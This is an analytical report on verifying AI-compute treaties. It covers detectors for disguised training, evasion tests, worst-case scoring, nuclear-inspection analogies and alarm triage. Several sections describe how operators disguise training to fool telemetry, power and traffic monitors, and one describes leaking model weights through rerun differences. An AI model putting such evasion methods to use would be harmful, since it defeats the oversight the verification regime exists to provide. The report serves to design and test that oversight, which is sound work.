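| Defense | Attack accuracy reported by its designers | Attack accuracy in the retest |
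|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95% |
| DFD | under 15% | 94% |
| BANP | 1–16% | 90% |
| BiMorphing | 19% | 81% |
| HyWF | 36% | 57% |
| TrafficSliver | under 16% | 5% |

The designers used different datasets, so the columns aren't an exact before-and-after comparison. For DFD, most of the gap probably arises because the classifier in the original test was trained on traces with a fixed amount of padding, then tested on traces where the amount varied. A classifier that was trained on the full range of padding amounts and also used packet timing scored only about one percentage point lower than on undefended traffic.

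The evidence on BANP is cleaner. Mathews and colleagues first confirmed on their own traces that BANP worked against a classifier trained on undefended traffic. They then trained a new classifier on traces that BANP had altered, and accuracy rose to 89.6%. The altered traces still contained the pages' patterns, but the first classifier had not been trained to find them under the noise.

TrafficSliver is the exception because it splits a page load across five paths, and the retest assumed an attacker who sees only one. Retraining can't recover traffic that the attacker never recorded. An observer who saw all five paths could reassemble the traffic, which would remove the protection. This suggests that an inspector may find it harder to make up for a missing tap than for an unfamiliar pattern on a tapped link.

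How effective a defense appears also depends on which classifier the tester picks. *Beyond a Single Perspective* applied one of three older defenses, chosen at random, to each trace from 95 websites. The eleven classifiers it tested ranged from 32% to 96% accuracy. The best was Robust Fingerprinting, which missed almost every visit when Shadbeh and colleagues moved it from Australia to Canada.

### Who moves last

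Mathews and colleagues trained on defended traffic because, in their words, the website attacker "always acts last". After users install a defense, the attacker can collect the altered traffic and train on it. Newer work has adopted this standard. *Adaptive Traffic Camouflage* (2026), which proposes a defense for internet-connected devices, uses it as the main test and trains a classifier from scratch for each defense on traffic altered by that defense.

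In a data center, either the operator or the inspector might be the last to adapt. An operator that learns how the detector works can design a disguise that may evade it, even if the detector catches every known disguise. If the inspector then gets examples of the new disguise, it can retrain the detector to recognize it, and the disguise may stop working.

Researchers who study attacks on machine-learning models call the second kind of test an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack that someone constructs after the defense is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works. If the designers then change the defense, the old result no longer counts and they need a new attack on the new version. (In that field the classifier is the defense. In this one, the detector takes its place.)

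Software that protects Tor users has to be public, so a website fingerprinting attacker can run it to make training data. An inspector would lack this advantage because the operator would keep its disguise secret.

### Disguised training in chip telemetry

The closest tests for AI training use measurements from the chips instead of network traffic. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, published by Rahman and Tajdari in June 2026, uses nine readings that NVIDIA chips report once a second, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine chip models. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 disguised as something else. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 included physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips.

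The classifier judged 30-second windows. Across the whole collection, its accuracy was 98.2%, its recall 98.9% and its false-positive rate 3.06%. Its precision was 97.4%, partly because training made up 62% of the runs. At the same error rates, precision would fall to 76% with 10 non-training windows for every training window (r = 10), 24% at r = 100 and about 3% at r = 1,000. A single lawful chip would set off about 88 false alarms a day. An inspector could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but this would lower recall somewhat.

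Rahman and Tajdari also ran the test of new hardware that the network prototypes lack. They trained the classifier on eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each one. Accuracy was 100% for eight of the nine and, according to the paper's table, 99.8% for NVIDIA's B200 (the text gives 99.4%). Training on only one chip model was riskier:

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy |
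|---|---|---|
| Eight chip models | The ninth | 99.8–100% |
| One data-center chip | Another data-center chip | above 90% |
| One consumer chip | A data-center chip | often below 50% |

These results are encouraging for an inspector whose reference cluster is a generation behind, provided it contains several kinds of chip. But many of the same programs had also run on the other chips, so the scores don't measure how well the classifier would handle an unfamiliar program on an unfamiliar chip. Each run used at most eight chips, all in one machine.

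The results also depend on the assumption that the operator can't falsify the readings, which come from its own hardware. Rahman and Tajdari say preventing falsification would require tamper-resistant components in the chips and a secure channel to the inspector.

### Holding out a disguise

A classifier can fairly easily detect a disguise it has trained on. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected every family of disguise it had seen 100% of the time. To estimate how well it would detect new disguises, they used held-out-strategy testing. They sorted the disguises into 20 families, trained the classifier on ordinary work and 19 of the families, and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each family. This is the same procedure as holding out a site or an operator, except that the group left out is a family of disguises.

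The researchers developed the disguises over five rounds and retrained the classifier after each. In the last round, the people designing the disguises could examine the classifier's internal workings.

| Family of disguises | Detected after training on undisguised work only | Detected when held out |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest of the 18 designed without inside knowledge | 11% | 59% |
| Second hardest of the 18 | 0% | 80% |
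| Four families that spread training over several chips | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| Easier of the two designed with inside knowledge | – | 87% |
| Harder of the two designed with inside knowledge | – | 43% |

The mean was 95.2% over the 18 families designed from outside and 92.2% over all 20. Fifteen of the 20 families scored above 90%. The results for several chips were the best, and they are also the most relevant to large training runs, which need many chips.

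The designers of the disguises had studied the classifier from the fourth round, and that version caught one of their disguises only 6% of the time. Rahman and Tajdari got the 43% and 87% figures after retraining the classifier on the other disguises from the final round. Nobody attacked the retrained version with knowledge of how it worked, so these are not results against an adaptive attack.

The three figures for disguises designed with inside knowledge therefore describe different situations. An inspector's detection rate might be as low as 6% if the operator has studied the detector in use, roughly 43–87% if the inspector has since retrained on similar tricks, and 100% if the inspector has obtained recordings of that exact disguise. Rahman and Tajdari call for more rounds to find out whether resistance to such attacks improves in general or whether an attacker with inside knowledge can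 always win.

### The same test with a current probe

In September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp published a similar test in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a probe around the power cable of a single NVIDIA H200 so that they didn't have to rely on the operator's own readings. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs, and 680 recordings of disguised training. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on ordinary recordings of models it hadn't been trained on.

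The classifier was then tested on each of the four disguises after learning from only the other three. It detected at least 99% of the AI training for three of them. For the fourth, a variant of LoRA, the average detection rate over the 17 models had a 95% interval of 48–88%. An unfamiliar language model reduced detection of this variant less than the unfamiliar disguise did, with an interval of 86–100% when the classifier had seen all four disguises but not the model.

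An additional rule raised detection of the fourth disguise to at least 98%. But Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule specifically to catch that disguise, so 98% is not a result for an unseen strategy, even though they kept the recordings of it out of the classifier's training data. A fair test of the rule would need a fifth disguise. (The two researchers also cite Rahman and Tajdari's held-out mean as 98.2%. That figure is the accuracy across the whole collection, and the held-out mean over all 20 families was 92.2%.)

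Two months later, Kimpson ran both of their published detectors on new recordings from the same type of chip. The detector trained without disguises completely missed the hardest hidden run and wrongly flagged 2.4% of the windows in which a model was only reading prompts. The detector trained with disguises caught the hidden run but also flagged every prompt-reading window. The new recordings came from a much smaller model and a different measuring setup, so some of this is ordinary train-test mismatch. Still, high recall on disguised training means little by itself, because a detector that flags everything would also achieve it. Kimpson recommends holding out permitted workloads as well as attacks for testing.

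Kimpson's monitor, which learned only from declared work, flagged at least 99.9% of windows in each of five groups of disguised training. Learning only from declared work is an advantage, because an operator then has to imitate that work closely and can't just avoid looking like training. But nobody adapted the disguises to the monitor, and the five groups didn't include the LoRA variant that had caused the most trouble before. The margin was also thin. Declared work scored 0.39 to 0.68, and the lowest-scoring window of the hardest hidden run scored 0.658, while the threshold could plausibly have been as high as 0.641.

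With faulty calibration data, the monitor missed that run entirely but flagged more than 99% of windows of undisguised training. An inspector who tested the monitor with an undisguised training job would have concluded that it worked. Kimpson therefore recommends using test jobs that resemble declared work as closely as the hidden training would.

### Why the worst case matters more than the mean

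Averaging scores across strategies assumes that the operator picks one at random. An operator who knows the scores would pick the strategy with the lowest one. For the 18 families designed from outside, the mean score is 95.2%, but the lowest is 59%.

The mean also depends on which disguises the researchers included. If Rahman and Tajdari had added 20 more families that their classifier always caught, the mean over all families would have risen from 92.2% to 96.1%, but the classifier would have been no better at catching an operator who used the hardest disguise.

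Even the score of the hardest disguise can be too optimistic, because different disguises may suit different jobs. In this invented example, the tester tries two disguises on 100 training jobs:

| Jobs | Caught with disguise A | Caught with disguise B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | No | Yes |
| 20 | Yes | No |

The detector catches 80% of jobs under either disguise, so the mean and the minimum are both 80%. But an operator who chooses the better disguise for each job is caught only 60% of the time. Let d(j, s) be 1 if the detector catches job j under strategy s and 0 if it doesn't. The three measures are

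mean = average over s and j of d(j, s),

worst strategy = minimum over s of [average over j of d(j, s)],

worst case per job = average over j of [minimum over s of d(j, s)].

If every strategy is tested on the same jobs, no measure is higher than the one above it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends the per-example version for attacks on machine-learning models, partly because it avoids unhelpful results in which one defense is better against attack X and another is better against attack Y.

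The worst case can be too pessimistic if the operator doesn't know which disguise works best, or if that disguise makes training too slow to be worthwhile. Keeping the detector secret would make the best disguise harder to find, but a government would probably want to know what an inspector's equipment does before allowing it into a data center. An inspector who relied on secrecy would also need a fallback in case the secret got out.

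### Strategies that nobody tried

The lowest score among the tested strategies is only an upper limit on the worst-case score, because an untested strategy could score lower. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) makes the same objection to the fixed sets of attacks that researchers use to rank machine-learning models, because these sets leave an unknown gap between measured and worst-case performance. A confidence interval can't close this gap, since it treats the tested strategies as a random sample of all strategies, and an operator doesn't choose at random.

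Kimpson and colleagues' tests in a simulated data center show how easily a test can miss the worst case. They tried eight kinds of disguise across 46 planned settings. Their detector caught at least 95% of five-minute recordings in 43 of those settings, but the most effective setting hid 55% of recordings. They then tried another version of the same disguise, which hid 73%. If they had stopped after the planned settings, they would have understated the worst case by 18 percentage points.

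Even their day-long test would never have caught 25 of the 200 runs that used the stronger version, because the evidence against those runs did not build up over time. The researchers limit their claims to the strategies they considered.

The alternative to a list of strategies is a bound that covers all of them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much hidden computation could fit inside a given power reading, whatever the operator did. They define

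β = largest hidden computation that the reading can't rule out / the machine's full capacity.

The capacity in the denominator assumes the number format that the operator declared. Some formats run faster, so β can exceed 1.

| Situation | β |
|---|---|
| Upper bound from power readings alone | 1.16 |
| Hidden work shown to be possible | at least 0.41 |
| Upper bound with the most additional checks, including repeating the declared work | 0.059 |

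With power readings alone, an inspector can't rule out that the machine did more hidden work than its entire declared capacity. This bound is weak, but no new evasion method can break it as long as its assumptions hold. It assumes that the meter is trustworthy, that the declared work ran, and that energy use per operation stays within the range the researchers measured on NVIDIA A100 chips. Nobody appears to have worked out a comparable bound for network traffic. That would require knowing the most useful training possible with a given amount of communication, which keeps changing as training methods improve.

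Until such a bound exists, a test of a network detector will depend on how hard someone tried to beat it. The testers should give the finished detector to an independent team, let it design disguises with full knowledge of how the detector works, and allow no retraining before the final score. The report should then include:

- detection for each disguise and the worst case per job, as well as the mean
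- false-positive rates on kinds of lawful work that the detector hasn't seen
- the size of the team, the time it had and the methods it wasn't allowed to use

Two people finding no way to evade detection in a week is much weaker evidence than 20 people finding none in a year, although both would appear in a table as "no successful evasion".

The inspector can also keep old measurements and check them again after learning how an operator disguised its training. The two-server prototype recorded average traffic every 15 seconds. At eight bytes per reading, a year of records for 10,000 links would need about 170 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If inspectors later learned of a disguise, they could retrain the detector and run it on the stored data. This would work only if the averages still contained some trace of the training, and the operator might already have the finished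 model by then.

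## From a detector's alarm to a treaty finding

Even a well-tested detector only raises alarms. Someone then has to decide which alarms to investigate and what evidence would justify an accusation. Nuclear inspectors and analysts who look for nuclear tests have made such decisions for decades with imperfect instruments.

### How nuclear inspectors set their error rates

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its safeguards glossary, IAEA (2022), defines a "significant quantity" of each material, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, and inspectors plan their work to detect losses of that size. Before running any statistical test, they set the false-alarm probability, usually to a small value such as 1%, to limit the number of discrepancies they must investigate.

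That choice determines how precise the measurements must be. Suppose inspectors compare a plant's plutonium records with its measured stock, and the difference has a standard error of σ. With a false-alarm probability of 1%, they raise an alarm when the apparent loss exceeds 2.33σ. To detect a real loss of 8 kilograms 90% of the time, they need

(2.33 + 1.28) × σ ≤ 8 kg, or σ ≤ 2.2 kg.

At a large plant where σ is 10 kilograms, the same test would detect the loss only about 6% of the time. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, which don't depend on weighing everything accurately.

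For material in separate containers, the agency calculates how many to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)).

Here N is the number of containers, D is the smallest number a cheater would have to tamper with, and β is the acceptable chance of missing them all. If 200 containers hold 2 kilograms of plutonium each, a cheater has to empty at least four to get 8 kilograms.

| Verification level | Desired detection probability | Containers to check out of 200 |
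|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 11 |
| Medium | 50% | 32 |
| High | 90% | 88 |

The formula assumes that inspectors recognize every emptied container they check, so the real detection probability may be lower.

A failed check goes through several stages of review before it can become a finding against a country. Inspectors first treat an inconsistency in the records as a discrepancy and look for an innocent explanation. If the discrepancy involves a significant difference in the amount of material, they classify it as a possible anomaly. A separate group then evaluates everything the agency knows about the country, and other committees review the group's report before the agency draws its yearly conclusion.

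An AI treaty would need its own significant quantity, such as a certain number of chip-hours of training. Otherwise, a detector's recall could come mostly from catching runs that are too large to hide or too small to matter.

### How analysts sort possible nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) has a worldwide network of seismic, underwater and infrasound stations, although the treaty has not yet entered into force. The organization's software produces lists of possible events one, four and six hours after the signals arrive. Analysts review the six-hour list, correct its errors and add events the software missed.

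Qorbani, Wang and colleagues, in *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*, count 1,270,000 automatic events between June 1999 and May 2023. Analysts saved 945,000 events, of which 760,000 met the stricter standard for the official reviewed bulletin. That standard requires, among other things, detection by at least three primary stations.

The saved events include some that analysts added themselves, so subtracting these totals doesn't give the share of automatic events that analysts rejected. In recent years, those additions have made up about a fifth of saved events. If the share was similar throughout, about 756,000 saved events came from the automatic list, and analysts discarded or merged the remaining 40% of that list. Alamneh, Qorbani Chegeni and colleagues give invalid detections and too few seismic stations as reasons for rejection.

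Most events in the reviewed bulletin are natural, so another program looks for signs that an event wasn't a nuclear explosion. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham give the expected results:

| Result of screening | Share of reviewed events |
|---|---|
| Screened out as natural or non-nuclear | 32% |
| Too small to consider | 35% |
| Insufficient data | 19% |
| Not screened out | 14% |

Ali and Alamneh count 815,005 reviewed events from 2000 to 2024. At these rates, the program would have failed to screen out about 114,000 of them, yet North Korea's six nuclear tests were the only declared ones in those years. The organization gives its data and analyses to member states, which draw their own conclusions. If every event left after screening led to an accusation instead, the low base rate of nuclear tests would make the program useless.

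The test-ban network can tolerate many false alarms because analysts can dismiss them using recordings they already have. An inspector who needs an operator's records to explain each alarm would work more slowly. Even the test-ban analysts are short of time. According to Qorbani and colleagues, new stations and better software have increased the number of events much faster than the number of analysts. At least 20% of the work exceeds the unit's capacity, and the unit often needs two outside helpers.

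### Why the base rate depends on the monitoring

Unlike an earthquake, a government may change its behavior in response to inspectors. Rudolf Avenhaus and colleagues, who worked on nuclear safeguards, analyzed such situations as inspection games, in which the inspector and the potential violator each take the other's strategy into account.

In a simple version, an operator gains G from a covert run that inspectors miss, loses C if they catch it, and gets nothing extra by complying. If p is the probability of detection, cheating pays on average when

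(1 − p) × G > p × C, or p < G / (G + C).

A detection probability above 20% is enough to deter the operator if the loss is four times the gain, but it has to exceed 90% if the loss is only a ninth of the gain. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* uses similar reasoning and adds that a covert cheater has to evade every random check to stay hidden.

The inspector also has costs. Suppose an inspection costs $1 million and always finds a covert run if there is one, and that finding one is worth $1 billion to the inspector's side. An inspector who decides case by case will inspect only if the chance of a violation is at least 0.1%. If nobody cheated, the inspector would stop inspecting, and cheating would become attractive again. In equilibrium, the chance of cheating is 0.1%, or about 1,000 lawful operators for each violator. An inspector who publicly commits to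 frequent inspections can do better, because a rational operator then has no reason to cheat.

Real governments don't calculate this precisely, but the game shows why nobody can treat the base rate as fixed. Good monitoring makes violations rarer, which lowers precision even if the detector stays the same. If nearly all alarms are false, the detector may be bad or deterrence may be working. If operators learn that a detector is out of date, violations may become more common, especially in the places and forms it is least likely to catch.

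### Confirmation from a second source

A second source of evidence can raise precision if it is unlikely to repeat the first one's mistakes. For example, seismic signals can reveal an explosion but can't prove that it was nuclear. After North Korea announced a nuclear test in February 2013, the CTBTO detected radioactivity from it, which was strong confirmation that the explosion was nuclear. No other organization detected any, so a failure to find radioactivity would have been only weak evidence that the explosion wasn't nuclear.

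Pulls and Dahlberg (2020), in *Website Fingerprinting with Website Oracles*, studied how an attacker can check a fingerprinting match against a second source. A website oracle is any source that reveals whether someone visited a particular website over Tor at a particular time. It doesn't identify the visitor. Possible sources include web server logs, records of domain-name lookups and the automated auctions for online advertising. When a classifier matches a person's traffic to a monitored site, the attacker checks the oracle for a visit to that site over Tor at that time. If the oracle shows no such visit, the attacker discards the match.

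Pulls and Dahlberg simulated the oracle to avoid harming real users. They assumed 140 million website visits a day over Tor, or about 160 in the 100 milliseconds that they usually allowed for a match. An obscure site is unlikely to be among those 160 by chance. For monitored sites ranked around 10,000th in popularity, the oracle cut the classifier's false-positive rate from between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 to about one in a million. With 90% recall and 1,000 unmonitored visits for each monitored one, a fall from 1 in 1,000 to one in a million would raise precision from 47% to 99.9%. (The test consisted of ten repetitions with 100,000 unmonitored traces, so the lower rate is based on very few false alarms.)

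The oracle helps much less with the most popular sites, because someone on Tor is nearly always visiting them. Similarly, a report that some cluster in a country was training a model that day would confirm almost any alarm there. A useful report would have to name the servers and the hours.

An unreliable oracle also helps less. In one simulation, the oracle recorded only half of the visits, and when it had no record of a visit, it still answered yes half of the time. It therefore confirmed the half of real visits it had recorded and, by luck, half of the rest, so the attacker kept about 75% of the classifier's recall. Slightly more than half of the false alarms remained.

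With a good oracle, false alarms are no longer the attacker's main problem, so Pulls and Dahlberg recommend judging website defenses by how far they reduce recall. An inspector with good confirmation could likewise lower the detector's threshold, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer covert runs. The source of confirmation can be slow or expensive, since the inspector consults it only after an alarm.

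Tor users can't easily alter the records that an oracle relies on, but an operator may control much of the evidence that an inspector would use for confirmation:

| Second source | What it could establish | How an operator might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Which job the operator reported for those servers and hours | Give a false purpose |
| Record of inputs and outputs | Whether traffic matches the declared job | Use an untapped link |
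| Recomputation | Whether the declared program gives the recorded result | Run extra work alongside it |
| Site visit | Whether the chips, cables and taps match the records | Stop the run before inspectors arrive |

A second detector may be less independent than any of these. Permitted fine-tuning, for example, could set off both a traffic detector and a power detector, because it is training.

### Accounting for all of the traffic

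If the operator must declare every job, the inspector can check whether the declared jobs account for all the traffic. Any unexplained traffic is then a discrepancy, whether or not it looks like training. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared work is what the operator claims and checking that there is no undeclared work. The second task includes looking for hidden data centers, which taps in known data centers can't reveal.

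*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a way to check the declared work:

1. Taps calculate hashes of the traffic as it passes, and the inspector receives only the hashes.
2. The operator keeps the original data and a manifest, which lists the job that produced each part of the traffic.
3. The inspector later chooses hashes at random, and the operator sends the corresponding data to an isolated group of computers in the same building.
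4. Each side's own computers rerun the job there, and they release a result only if they agree.

An operator who can't produce data that matches a hash has failed the check. A rerun that gives a different answer is more ambiguous, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault.

An inspector can use the nuclear agency's formula to estimate how many jobs to rerun. If an operator declares 10,000 equal jobs and must falsify 100 of them to hide a covert run, rerunning 228 gives a 90% chance of checking at least one false job. But if the operator could hide the whole run behind one large false job, the inspector would have to rerun 9,000 for the same chance. Selecting chip-hours at random instead of jobs is safer. False work that takes up 1% of all chip-hours would then have about a 90% chance of appearing in a sample of 228, however the operator divided it into jobs.

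For this kind of accounting, the inspector needs taps on every outside link and enough physical security to rule out hidden ones. The operator has to store huge amounts of data, and reruns have to reproduce the original results almost exactly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. Each could interrupt a job and create an innocent discrepancy.

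Small differences between reruns are also a security problem, because an operator could hide data in them. If each token an AI model produced carried a tenth of a bit of hidden data, the same cluster could leak 40 megabits per second at full use, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exactly repeatable computation would prevent this kind of leak, but nobody has tested the full design.

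Taps at the cluster's boundary would still miss training that stays inside, so the inspector also has to account for the chips' time. Scher and Thiergart propose having operators show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. This could require very thorough checks at a large company. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* estimates that training a 60-trillion-parameter model, ten times the size it assumes for today's frontier, would take about 69 million chip-hours. That is only 3% of the chip-hours available in a year to a company with 260,000 chips.

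Lucid Computing proposes a version of the bandwidth limits that Scher and Thiergart suggested. Its design would cap each group of 72 chips at one gigabit per second of outside traffic. It would also send users' requests to groups at random, so that groups could not easily pass work to chosen partners. Based on an AI-generated analysis, the company estimates that training the 60-trillion-parameter model under this design would take at least 350 times as many chip-hours. Nobody has built the system or tried to defeat it. The company acknowledges that recomputation could provide stronger guarantees and that its own design is weaker against smaller models and new training methods.

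### A year of alarms

A hypothetical example shows why alarms need confirmation. Inspectors monitor 2,000 clusters, or 24,000 cluster-months a year, and one cluster hosts a covert run for three months. The detector has 98% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate, both measured per cluster-month, so it raises about 3 true alarms and 120 false ones that year. If the false-positive rate rises to 3% because the real background traffic includes more kinds of lawful work than the test did, there are about 720 false alarms, and only 0.4% of all alarms are correct.

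Recall could also be lower than in the test. In this example, it is 85% at a new site, 65% if the detector is also six months old, and 20% if the operator has also adapted. These figures are guesses, but published tests of disguised training include detection rates as low as 6%. The detector in this example flags the covert run in all three months or in none, because its errors are likely to repeat.

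Inspectors can make 60 site visits a year. With no further evidence, they choose which alarms to investigate at random. They can instead check every alarm first against the operator's declarations and a sample of its records. This check clears 95% of false alarms but has a 10% chance of clearing the covert run too.

| Conditions | Expected true alarms | False alarms | Chance of visiting the covert run, alarms chosen at random | Chance with a records check first |
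|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the laboratory | 2.9 | 120 | 85% | 88% |
| More varied lawful work | 2.9 | 720 | 22% | 88% |
| Also a new site | 2.6 | 720 | 19% | 77% |
| Also a six-month-old detector | 2.0 | 720 | 15% | 59% |
| Also an adapting operator | 0.6 | 720 | 5% | 18% |

In the second row, the detector recognizes the covert run as well as in the first, but the inspectors probably never visit it because they run out of visits. The records check leaves only about 36 false alarms, so the inspectors can visit every remaining site. If each check takes two working days, 720 checks would occupy about seven people for a year, a modest amount of work for raising the chance of a visit from 22% to 88%.

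The check can't help when the detector raises no alarm. Against the adapting operator, the inspectors would have about 24 visits left over, but if they used those visits on random clusters, they would have only about a 0.3% chance of finding the run while it was active. Randomly recomputing declared work would cover many more clusters at a lower cost, so inspectors should do some of this whether or not there is an alarm.

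### False accusations and missed runs

How certain inspectors need to be depends on what they are about to do. Let F be the harm from taking a step against an innocent operator, and M the harm from failing to take it against a guilty one. If P is the probability of a violation, the step is worthwhile when

P × M > (1 − P) × F, or P > F / (F + M).

For a confidential records check, F might be a thousandth of M, so P needs to exceed only 0.1%, and the 0.4% probability after an alarm in the second row is enough. A site visit is more disruptive. If F is a twentieth of M, P has to exceed about 5%, and after the records check it is about 7%, which is enough for a visit. But 7% is far too low for a public accusation, which would need a probability above 50% even if a false accusation did no more harm than a missed run, and above 90% if it did nine times as much.

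People will disagree about these harms. A missed run might produce a dangerous model that its owner can copy and keep. But a false accusation could end the treaty, after which every party might train such models openly. It could also make governments less willing to believe a later, true accusation. A reasonable response is to investigate quickly and confidentially on weak evidence, but to accuse only when several independent sources agree.

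The parties also need to agree on how an investigation ends. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* warns that the agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as cheating. But deterrence would weaken if operators could dismiss every discrepancy as a fault. The overview recommends that the parties test the system for typical false alarms and agree in advance on how much more an operator must disclose at each stage.

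Inspectors may not need to prove that training took place. The IAEA's list of possible anomalies includes denial of access, evidence of tampering with its equipment, and failure to reach a safeguards objective for any reason. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself. An operator that withheld records would then be in breach whether or not it had trained a model. The penalty for refusing would have to be severe enough that a guilty operator couldn't benefit by accepting it instead of cooperating.

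### What an accuracy claim should report

Anyone who claims a detector is accurate enough for a treaty should report at least the following figures. The examples describe the invented detector.

| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit of observation and smallest violation covered | One cluster-month, 1,000 chips in use throughout |
| Recall, with the number of independent runs | 98%, or 196 of 200 runs (95% interval 95–99%) |
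| False-positive rate, with the number of independent workloads | 3%, or 60 of 2,000 workloads (95% interval 2.3–3.8%) |
| False-positive rate for each kind of lawful work | From 0.2% for inference to 35% for permitted fine-tuning |
| Precision at several base rates | 77% at r = 10, 25% at 100, 3% at 1,000 and 0.3% at 10,000 |
| Recall on sites, operators and hardware absent from training | 85% at the worst new site |
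| Recall by age of detector | 65% at that site after six months |
| Worst recall against an informed operator, with the effort spent | 20%, after ten people tried for three months |
| Share of links tapped and of traffic discarded | 90% tapped, 5% discarded |
| Time from the start of a run to the first alarm | Nine days for half of the detected runs |
| Alarms per year and work per alarm | About 720 for 2,000 clusters, two working days each |
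| Effect of the second source | Clears 95% of false alarms and 10% of true ones |

Testers should measure the second source's effect on alarms the detector has raised, because multiplying error rates from two separate tests is valid only if the sources' errors are independent.
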